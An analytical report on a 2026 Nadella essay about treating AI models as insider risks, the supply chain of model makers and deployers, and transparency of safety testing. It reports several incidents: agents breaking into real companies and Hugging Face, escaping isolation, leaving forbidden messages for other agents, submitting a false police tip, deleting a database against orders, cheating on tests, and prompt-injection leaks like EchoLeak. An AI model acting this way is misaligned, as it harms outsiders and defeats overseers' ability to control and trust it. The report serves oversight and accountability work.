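# Nadella's call for an AI emergency brake and the division of safety responsibility between model makers and deployers

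## What Nadella wrote and who is in the AI supply chain

On 10 October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive of Microsoft, published a short essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, on his personal site and as a long post on the social network X. He argues that an organisation stays responsible for what an AI system does on its behalf, whatever the company that trained the system has promised, and that an authorised person must always be able to stop the system partway through a task. He likens this power to an emergency brake.

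Microsoft has a stake in nearly every part of the question. It sells AI products to businesses, runs other companies' models in its data centres, owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading model makers, and trains its own models under the name MAI. Nadella mentions none of this and names no company, including his own, so any implications for Microsoft or its suppliers are the reader's inference.

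### The argument in order

Nadella begins with ordinary software. When a conventional program misbehaves, an engineer can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code. This is not possible with a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and no one can identify the weights or training examples that produced a given answer. Nadella states this more flatly than a specialist might, since researchers can trace some behaviours part of the way back. But his point holds well enough for a company that has bought access to a model, which cannot inspect it after an accident to find the fault.

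Companies nevertheless give these models their most sensitive data and let them take what he calls "mission-critical actions". He is thinking of agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools, files or other software. A chatbot that nobody fully understands can give a bad answer, which a person may or may not act on. An agent can send the email or delete the file itself. (Nadella's term for all this is "Super Intelligence". Many writers keep that phrase for AI well beyond the best human experts, but he applies it to systems already in use.)

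He then turns to responsibility: "A model provider's assurances do not relieve us of that responsibility." The "model provider" is the model maker, the company that trains the model, and its assurances are statements, with or without evidence, that the model is safe enough for some use. Because a model is both opaque and powerful, it is risky to take the maker's word for its safety, but this doesn't settle who should answer for any resulting harm. For that, Nadella needs a further premise, perhaps that whoever delegates a task is responsible for how it gets done, as an employer is with staff. The rest of the essay suggests that he holds this view, but he never argues for it.

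Nadella concludes that "we need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". By this he means that the company using a model should decide what it can reach, what it can do and when it must stop, even if another company supplied it. He sets aside alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims people intend, which he calls hard. He wants to start with engineering, by surrounding a model whose output varies from run to run with software that behaves the same way every time, and adding human controls and dependable operating procedures.

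Nadella models this engineering on how companies manage insider risk, the danger that someone with authorised access does harm, deliberately or not. He would treat every frontier model as an insider risk, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He adds that a model need not be malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He favours the comparison because companies have decades of practice in verifying people's identities, limiting what they can access, logging what they do and isolating systems they have no reason to use.

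Nadella's argument is about what the users of AI must do for themselves, but only model makers can meet one of his demands. He calls it non-negotiable that people can read a model's chain of thought, the working that a model writes out on its way to an answer. He will not accept "neuralese", reasoning that a model carries on in its internal numbers instead of words, as an excuse for opacity. Whether a model reasons in legible text depends on how its maker trained it. Nadella also says that legible reasoning is too weak to depend on, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's output a consistently faithful account of what the model is doing.

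Nadella recommends that models test and check one another, but he warns that a company can end up with one opaque system monitoring another, or "nested black boxes". The controls therefore have to sit outside the model. He traces this to a computer security rule from the 1970s that no program should be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its own permissions. For AI, he takes the rule to mean separating the model, the actions it can take, and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tasks, passes on its actions and returns the results.

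Seven principles follow.

- Model diversity: no important outcome depends on one model alone, and no model checks its own work.
- Observing everything: each meaningful action leaves a record that people can read and nobody can alter.
- Verifiability: testing covers the whole system and never stops, and it takes in failures, attacks and system changes as well as successful tasks.
- Independent controls: the organisation decides for itself what a model can reach and do.
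- Independent auditability: no single model controls both a system's behaviour and the evidence about that behaviour.
- Containment: the organisation assumes from the start that the model may be under hostile control, limits it accordingly, and can pause it or shut it down mid-task.
- Incident disclosure: after a failure, the people affected hear of it in good time, and the industry learns what went wrong and which controls failed.

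The emergency brake takes up two sentences of the sixth item. Nadella groups all seven items under "observability", though at least the last two fit that label only loosely. He twice calls for industry standards without saying who should write them, and he gives no timetable. The essay ends with the paradox that the most trustworthy system is the one that lets people "trust the model the least".

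### One office assistant, five parties

Nadella mostly writes that "we" have to do all this, and in one place "orgs". This leaves it unclear who is responsible, because a sale usually involves more than two companies.

Suppose an insurance company gives its claims staff an office assistant that Microsoft built on a model trained by another company. A claims handler asks it to read a new file, compare the claim with the policy and email the claimant a reply. Microsoft's software, called the harness, collects the documents that the handler's account can open, adds standing instructions and passes everything to the model. The model runs on a cloud company's computers and sends back text, which includes a draft and a request to take an action, such as sending the email. The model cannot send anything itself, so the harness either carries out the request through the insurer's mail system or refuses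 it.

The parties form an AI supply chain, with the model maker furthest upstream and the user furthest downstream. Each can see and change things that the others usually cannot.

| Party | In the example | What it alone can see | What it alone can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The company that trained the model | The training data, the training process and any test results it keeps to itself | The model's weights |
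| Host | The cloud company that runs the model and sells access to it | The state of the machines and the traffic through them | Whether the model keeps running on those machines |
| Application builder | Microsoft | The harness's code, and patterns of failure across all its customers | The assistant's tools, default settings and confirmation steps |
| Deployer | The insurer | Which records are sensitive, and what a wrong action would cost | Staff permissions, and which jobs go to the assistant at all |
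| User | The claims handler | What the request was meant to achieve | The wording of the request, and what happens to the draft |

In practice, one company can fill several of these roles. If the model runs in Microsoft's own cloud, Microsoft is both host and application builder. A model maker that sells an assistant directly to businesses fills the top three rows. An insurer with good engineers might buy bare access to a model and write its own harness, taking over the application builder's row along with the extra control and work. If the weights are open, the maker is no longer the only one who can change them, since anyone with a copy can train it further. "Deployer" therefore describes a role, and how much a deployer can do depends on how many other roles it has taken on.

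The table also shows that the insurer depends on Microsoft for part of the brake. The insurer can disconnect the assistant from its mail system or suspend the handler's account at any time. But to pause one task halfway and leave everything else running, it needs a control inside the harness, which Microsoft has to build. Nadella's wording for independent controls allows for this. He writes that organisations "should be able to" determine what a model can do, which places a responsibility on both the deployer and whoever must supply the means.

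The table omits one party, the claimant, who has no contract with Microsoft or the model maker and may not know that a model read the file. Of the seven principles, only the one on incident disclosure mentions people in that position.

### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose now that an attacker has hidden a line of text in the claim file telling any AI that reads it to forward the claimant's medical records to an outside address, and the assistant does so. Asking who was responsible raises at least three questions, which can have different answers.

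One is preventive duty, which concerns who had to act beforehand. The model maker could have trained the model to resist instructions found in documents. Microsoft could have made the harness require confirmation before anything left the company. The insurer could have kept medical records out of the assistant's reach. All three can have this duty in full at the same time. A lapse by one does not excuse the others and, if anything, makes their precautions more valuable.

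Accountability is about who must explain the incident to the claimant, a regulator or a court. The insurer is the obvious party to ask first, because it chose the tool and the claimant is its customer. It knows that the records left, but it would need Microsoft's logs to see which document the harness fed to the model and what action the model returned. Perhaps only the maker knows whether similar tricks had worked on the model in testing. An insurer with no right to that information cannot fully explain the incident, even if it is required to.

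Liability is about who must pay for the claimant's loss. Unlike the other two, it is a sum of money that companies can divide among themselves. A court may allow the claimant to recover all of it from any one of several companies, but once they have settled up, the more one company bears, the less the others do. A contract can shift that burden from Microsoft to the insurer, but it cannot transfer the maker's ability to retrain the model.

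Whether responsibility moves from makers to deployers or is only added to deployers therefore depends on what "responsibility" means. Deployers can take on preventive duties without relieving makers of theirs, but someone has to bear each loss, so if deployers bear more of it, others bear less. Nadella uses the same word throughout, but his principles show what he means. Model diversity, verifiability, independent controls and containment are preventive duties, while observing everything, independent auditability and incident disclosure serve accountability. He doesn't say who pays for losses.

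Nadella does not say that makers are free of their responsibilities either. The customer stays responsible despite a maker's promise, but this does not change the maker's own duties. Parts of the essay point towards more responsibility for makers, most clearly the demand for legible reasoning, but also the request that disclosure cover "implementation details that change the behavior of agents at runtime". In the example, those details belong mostly to Microsoft and the model maker, and the insurer may never have seen them.

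Nadella's approach could reduce the pressure on makers to build safer models, even if nobody formally releases them from any responsibility. He sets alignment aside, which leaves out most of the work that only makers can do, and nearly everything he proposes happens outside the model. A business that followed his closing line and built its systems to trust the model as little as possible might see less reason to pay extra for a safer one. This is a guess about incentives, and Nadella does not address the possibility.

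### What the headlines made of it

Much of the press changed "insider risks" to "insider threats", including Prokerala's *Nadella calls for AI emergency brake* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS, and Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story. "Threat" suggests an enemy, but Nadella was careful to say that models need not be malicious. Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* describes him as urging companies to build "kill switches". He never uses that term, and it leaves out the milder half of his proposal, in which someone only pauses a task. The Bloomberg story also describes the brake as a way to stop agents "going rogue", a phrase that does not appear in his essay either.

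A subtler change concerns assurances. According to Bloomberg's summary, companies should not simply rely on what model makers tell them. This fairly describes the whole essay, since Nadella wants companies to assume the worst of a model from the start. But his actual sentence means that an insurer would still answer for the result even if it relied completely on the maker's word and was right to do so. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) is closer to the text on this point and also keeps the word "risks".

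The boldest reading came from a business newsletter, The Business Index, whose *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) promised to explain why "the cost and liability now sit with buyers" and hinted that building the brake was probably not Microsoft's job. Buyers who follow the advice may well have to pay for logging, testing and second models, but liability depends on contracts and law, which an essay by a chief executive doesn't change. The hint about the brake is at best half right. A company that writes its own harness would have to build its own brake, but in the office-assistant example much of that work would fall to Microsoft.

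Still, it was not unreasonable to suspect a commercial motive. Nadella had already warned businesses about the companies that make frontier models. In a June essay, he warned about a few models absorbing whole industries' expertise (IBTimes UK, *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*), and in July he warned about AI labs taking their customers' know-how (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg and IANS gave more immediate context, citing recent incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI that Nadella does not mention. These included a false tip that an Anthropic model submitted in a police homicide case and several hacks of third parties.

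Constantin reported that the post drew responses from Elon Musk and from Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, the division that trains the MAI models. Suleyman had spoken publicly about control of AI a month before the essay. According to Duprey (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Agrees*, he cited a particular security breach as proof that the industry had lost control of its own technology, and he wanted rival companies to coordinate before a worse one. His remedy starts at the opposite end of the supply chain from Nadella's and would require the companies that build AI to act together, while most of Nadella's principles would apply even if they never did.

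## The 2026 agent incidents and who could have prevented them

The press connected Nadella's essay with recent incidents. A day before he published it, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken actions on real websites that nobody at the company intended. During the summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Nearly all of these agents were working for the company that had trained them, so the incidents are awkward evidence for an essay about what AI users must do.

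### A police tip and twenty visa applications

On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller commercial models, invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page belonged to a site where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted the form as though it might know something about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The site's spam check was the only safeguard that visibly worked. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates Anthropic's call to 7 October, 81 days after the event.

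In another case, an Anthropic test model filed 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the US State Department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August, according to a department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic told the department on 8 October about incidents that, by the White House's account, it had discovered in late September. The White House then declared such reports mandatory but did not say what would happen to a company that failed to make one.

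Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) names neither organisation. It describes Claude submitting sensitive forms, using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reaching data that should have required a token or a fee, and getting round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. The company says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it notified every government agency involved. It attributes most of them to "persistence", a habit of working around a restriction when the task can't be done as given.

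These are the incidents deployers have most reason to study, because the tasks were so ordinary. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary of the report on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, lists web search, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. According to the summary, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, though it concedes that people give models vague tasks every day. Anthropic responded by changing its training, which only a model maker can do. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), and any organisation running an agent could do the same.

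### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's more serious cases came from tests of hacking ability. It searched for them only after OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In each, the company had asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and had told it that it had no internet access. In fact, the test environment, which came from an outside evaluation company called Irregular, was still connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

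Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security system removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

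In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By September Anthropic had gone through about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. The January break-in went undiscovered until August, and the earliest of the other three dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July disclosure by the time it published, and neither had detected anything. Once Anthropic looked, it moved quickly. It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the victims on 27 July.

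Each run involved between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time for an authorised person to use an emergency brake like the one Nadella calls for, but nobody was watching closely enough to know that they should. Anthropic lists live monitoring among the precautions that it or Irregular could have taken, and says the blocking monitors it has since built reliably catch this behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it would have wrongly concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. This is close to what Nadella fears from "nested black boxes". The January case lacked a different kind of brake. By Anthropic's brief description, the model broke into third parties' systems after being unable to abort its own task.

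Anthropic's account of what was at fault has changed. In July the company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blamed both its security and the models' behaviour. In September it said it had been too ready to accept what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped on its own kept attacking in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

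Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, which are the responsibility of the company that trains the model. It also still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline, as intended. The two explanations are compatible because Anthropic had a duty to prevent the incidents both as the model's maker and as the organisation running it, and it fell short on both. Irregular shared the second duty, although Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

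### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's case was larger. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe of its kind that OpenAI has identified, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models with reduced safeguards. The agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and searched other companies' systems for the test answers.

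The agents' main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) cite an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, which found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, though the company says they did not affect its customers' data.

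Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that it reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day and acknowledged its part on 21 July. Hugging Face therefore spent at least five days dealing with an attacker it could not identify.

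During that time, Hugging Face also had trouble using frontier models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attack events. It complained that the models' safety filters had blocked part of the analysis, The Record reports. Makers had built those filters to stop attackers, but they hindered a defender, while OpenAI's own agents had been running with fewer safeguards than its customers get. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

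OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent all this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reaching the internet and leaving messages for other agents, both forbidden. On 5 July, after agent activity caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, closed off one route and removed exposed credentials. Then the hacking tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know how significant the May messages were. In effect, OpenAI used its emergency brake and released it too early, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face. An insurer that could pause its office assistant would face the same problem if its claims department knew something its IT department didn't.

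Axios reports that Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, has said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### Failures in products that customers were using

In these incidents the public met the agents as bystanders. Several older failures reached paying customers through products, and they spread the blame differently.

In June 2025 Aim Security published details of EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email an employee a message containing instructions for the AI. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak company data, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack is very similar to the one using hidden text in the insurer's claim file. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected. Only Microsoft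 could repair the harness, but a customer could have reduced the danger by limiting what Copilot was able to search, and the model maker, OpenAI, could have trained its model to resist such instructions better.

Early in 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot summarise messages in users' Sent and Drafts folders, even where the customer had labelled them confidential and set a policy to keep the assistant away from them. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already entitled to see. Still, these customers had done roughly what Nadella asks by deciding for themselves what the AI could reach, and the control failed because it depended on Microsoft's code. A better-behaved model would not have prevented this, since the model was only summarising what the software gave it.

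In the third failure, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. He recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the database used for development from the live one. Lemkin could have kept valuable data away from an experimental tool, but Replit was much better placed to separate the databases by default. A model that followed instructions more reliably would also have helped.

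Anthropic also had a case of human insider risk. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected testers. They reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The model did not misbehave, and the group was apparently not using it for hacking.

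### Which party could have acted

The table compares these cases. "Customer" in the last column means an organisation that buys access to a model or a product built on one.

| Case | Model maker | Who was running the model | Who could have prevented the harm | Could a customer's controls have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip and visa applications, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, through training or by blocking form submissions | No |
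| Four break-ins during hacking tests, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Anthropic, through training; either company, by checking the connection or watching the runs | No |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, through training, stronger isolation or acting on the signs seen in May | No |
| Outsiders using Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Forum members, with a contractor's credentials | The contractor and Anthropic, through tighter control of access | No |
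| EchoLeak, 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft, for its customers | Microsoft, in the harness; OpenAI in part | Partly, by limiting what Copilot could search |
| Copilot and confidential emails, 2026 | Outside supplier | Microsoft, for its customers | Microsoft | No, because Microsoft's code failed to apply them |
| Deleted database, 2025 | Outside supplier | Replit, for Lemkin | Replit, by separating live data; the model maker in part | Partly, by keeping live data out of reach |

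As the last column shows, customers could not have prevented the laboratories' own incidents. Even if every insurer in the world had followed all seven of Nadella's principles, OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face, because no customer was deploying them. The maker and deployer were not always strictly the same company. Irregular supplied the environment for Anthropic's hacking tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5, but neither was an ordinary customer.

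The incidents are good evidence that whoever runs an agent needs the controls Nadella describes. A laboratory that runs its own model is a deployer, and most of what these laboratories lacked is what his principles call for: containment that held, records that somebody read in time, and a person able and ready to stop the run. But the incidents give little support for shifting the burden from makers to customers, because here the makers had failed to protect outsiders from their own agents.

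Some of these incidents are more likely than others to recur when customers use the models. A business could easily ask Haiku 4.5 to work through a set of web pages, and requiring a person to approve every form before it is submitted would then stop a false tip. The break-ins are less likely to recur, because Anthropic had told its models to hack something and had switched off the filters that come with its released products. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic also found that the filters on a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the incidents it had studied most closely. That is reassuring for customers, but the model maker supplies this protection, and customers largely have to take it on trust.

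These incidents cannot be used to calculate how often agents cause harm. Anthropic's first search found six offending runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but four of the six were attempts at the same exercise, the search missed a set of runs that included another incident, and the models were under instructions to attack. An insurer could learn almost nothing about its office assistant from that figure. The three product failures are well-known examples among many, so comparing their number with that of the laboratories' incidents would be equally pointless.

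Known incidents also come disproportionately from companies that look for them and publish what they find. Most of what is known about the laboratory cases comes from the laboratories themselves, which chose what to search for and how much to disclose. Anthropic, for example, withheld the names of the affected organisations. Hugging Face is the main exception, because it caught the intruder itself. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts only because it had kept them. A deployer that keeps no record of its agents' actions has nothing to search, so its incidents may never be counted.

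## What model makers promise and what deployers can check

Nadella says businesses should not rely on model makers' assurances. Whether he is right depends partly on what those assurances contain and partly on how much of that content a business like the insurer in the office-assistant example sees or could check.

### From the test to the buyer

Leading model makers put their assurances in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy that lists the dangers a maker tests for and the level of risk at which it would add safeguards or hold a model back. Microsoft has one too. A system card is published with a particular model and covers its abilities, the maker's tests and the known risks. Neither document is a warranty, so readers have to work out whether the maker's tests and conclusions cover the job they have in mind.

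The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much a model maker can leave out. Anthropic released the model in early 2026 and has since released several newer ones. The card reported that it passed nearly 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic called the test "saturated", meaning too easy to distinguish between strong models. But *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) points out that Anthropic reported the score without an audit for cheating.

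That omission could matter a lot. For the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis ran 22 frontier models through 23 hacking tasks and audited the record of every run. With no instructions about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. In the other passes, they searched the web for published solutions, read the answer in the test's files or used a similar trick. All but one of the models cheated. A pass rate alone can't show whether Opus 4.6 cheated in Anthropic's tests, and Kouremetis's results don't prove that it did.

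Makers run hacking tests largely to learn how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands, and for that purpose a score inflated by cheating overstates the danger, which is safer than understating it. But a buyer who takes the same score as a measure of skill will overestimate the model's ability. A buyer worried about insider risk would care more about the cheating than the score, because a model that reads the answer file instead of solving the problem might similarly misuse a claims database.

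A cloud company that hosts a model typically lists its name, its price and a short description, with a link to the maker's documents, so customers see the test conditions only if they follow the link. The host can also run the model with its weights rounded to fewer digits, known as quantization. This saves memory, but the rounded model may not behave exactly like the one the maker tested. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of what model makers publish, includes quantization among the things a maker should disclose.

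Microsoft, which builds the application, then adds standing instructions, a search function and the power to send email. Anthropic's Cybench score doesn't measure how the model behaves with those additions. Microsoft presumably tests the combination, and the insurer needs its results as well as Anthropic's. When the insurer's purchasing team asks whether the assistant is safe, it may be told that a leading laboratory tested the model thoroughly, which can be true but is almost no help in judging how the assistant will handle claims.

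Information also gets lost on its way from deployers to model makers, which makes it hard for makers to test for uses they don't know about. IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, told Wan and colleagues that they lack information from deployers about how much customers use the models and for what purposes.

### Why the insurer cannot repeat the tests

The insurer has no copy of the model's weights, so it could not check the system card by searching them for traces of a behaviour or by training the model further to see whether a hidden ability comes out. It also could not rule out that the model had seen the test questions during training, which would make a good score meaningless. Only someone with the training data can measure that overlap, and none of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored had published it. Makers also switch off the released product's filters for their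 most worrying tests, which a paying customer usually can't do.

The model may also change while keeping its name. Software often requests a model by a general name, which the maker or host sometimes reassigns to a newer version. A customer can avoid this by asking for a fixed, dated version, if one exists. Wan and colleagues report that six of the 13 companies disclosed no rules for numbering and retiring versions, although all 13 published a log of changes. Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the six, but the insurer in the example buys from Microsoft. If Microsoft changes the model behind the assistant, the insurer's tests from last month will have been run on a different product.

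The harness also affects how often models cheat. In a second stage, Kouremetis kept the same tasks and models and changed only the instructions. The strictest version listed the forbidden tricks and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. In four models, instructions against cheating increased it. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Wording alone changed the rate nearly fourfold, and the harness of a real office assistant differs from a laboratory's in far more than wording. The standing instructions that Microsoft writes may do as much for safety as some of the model maker's training, and the insurer may never see them.

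The insurer can still test the assistant it has bought on the kind of files it handles, which no maker can do for it. It could hide instructions in a few hundred invented claims and see how many the assistant obeys. This is close to what Nadella means by verifiability, since it tests the whole system. But the insurer would need about 300 tests without a single failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate on such files is below 1%, and it would have to start the count again whenever Microsoft changed the model or the harness.

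### How much the makers publish

For the 2025 edition of their index, Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about what each of 13 companies had disclosed. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then object. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The previous year's average was 58, but the two figures are not really comparable because the team made many questions stricter, wrote 55 new ones and kept only nine unchanged. The drop in companies' cooperation is better evidence of a retreat. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. Microsoft was among those that declined. One company, which Wan and colleagues do not name, objected that such openness was inappropriate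 for firms that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

The results that matter most to a deployer are these:

| What the maker tested | Companies that published results | Companies that published enough for others to repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | 12 of 13 | 2 |
| The model's risks, with results out at release | 4 of 13 | 1 |
| Whether the safeguards work | 3 of 13 | 0 |

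Anthropic and OpenAI appear in the middle column of all three rows and in the last column of none. They disclose more about risk than most of their competitors, but outsiders still have to accept the results without being able to check them. Wan and colleagues suggest that the drop from the first row to the second occurs because good results on ability help sell a model, while published risks could help an injured customer sue. Their scores are for models from around mid-2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and don't cover the cards for current models. A high score also shows only that a company is open, and a company could publish everything and still make a dangerous model.

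The 2025 AI Agent Index covers finished agents, which are closer to what the insurer is buying. According to its *Further Details*, seven specialists looked for 45 items of information on each of 30 products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, a tool for building business agents. They used only what was public at the end of 2025 and ran no tests of their own. They found no results from the company's internal safety tests for 25 products and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. The full paper, *2025 AI Agent Index*, reports that 135 of the 240 safety-related entries were blank.

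Only four products in the index came with safety tests of the agent itself rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The companies selling these agents had also trained the models. Most companies in the index build on someone else's model, and those that do had published no such tests. Agent safety tests are therefore most lacking from application builders, who are nearest to the insurer and know the most about the harness.

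A blank in the index means that the researchers found no public information. A large customer might get test results privately, under a confidentiality agreement, but a small one probably wouldn't. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% had replied by publication, and few of those had much to add.

According to the AI Agent Index, the long chain of suppliers means that "no single entity bears clear responsibility". This claim may be too pessimistic about preventive duties, but it describes accountability fairly, because nobody in the chain has all the information needed to explain how the finished agent will behave.

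### How often agents cheat

At the start of December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing the kind of figures that deployers lack. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares models on 17 safety tests, including one for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the check on its work without doing the work as intended. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

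Cheating here includes more than manipulating a score. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This resembles the Replit agent's deletion of Lemkin's database. The Hugging Face break-in also began as an attempt to cheat on a test.

A business may run an agent many times a day, so a 0.8% chance of cheating in each run can become a large chance of cheating at least once. If the agent cheats with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it never cheats in n runs is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For GPT-6.2 Astra over 100 runs, this is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%.

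| Model | Rate per run | At least one case in 10 runs | At least one case in 100 runs | Average number of cases in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 62.8 |

The insurer can't use this table to predict how often a model would cheat on its own claims. Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, but a test for cheating has to offer some way to cheat, and many claim files offer none. The 25 scenarios are also not a sample of anyone's real work. The average can hide large differences between scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%, but a business whose work resembled that one scenario would have a serious problem.

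It is also doubtful that the runs are independent. An insurer's runs share a model, a harness and often the same forms, so whatever causes the agent to fail once is likely to do so again. If failures cluster, the chance of 100 clean runs is higher than the formula suggests, but when failures do occur, there are many more of them. In the extreme case, the agent would have a 0.8% chance of cheating in all 100 runs and would otherwise cheat in none.

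The rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its range as 1.2% to 7.8%. Over 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one case would be between 70% and nearly 100%. Somebody also has to decide what counts as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that tests usually rely on human inspectors or AI judges, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni builds known loopholes into the tasks so that software can detect their use automatically.

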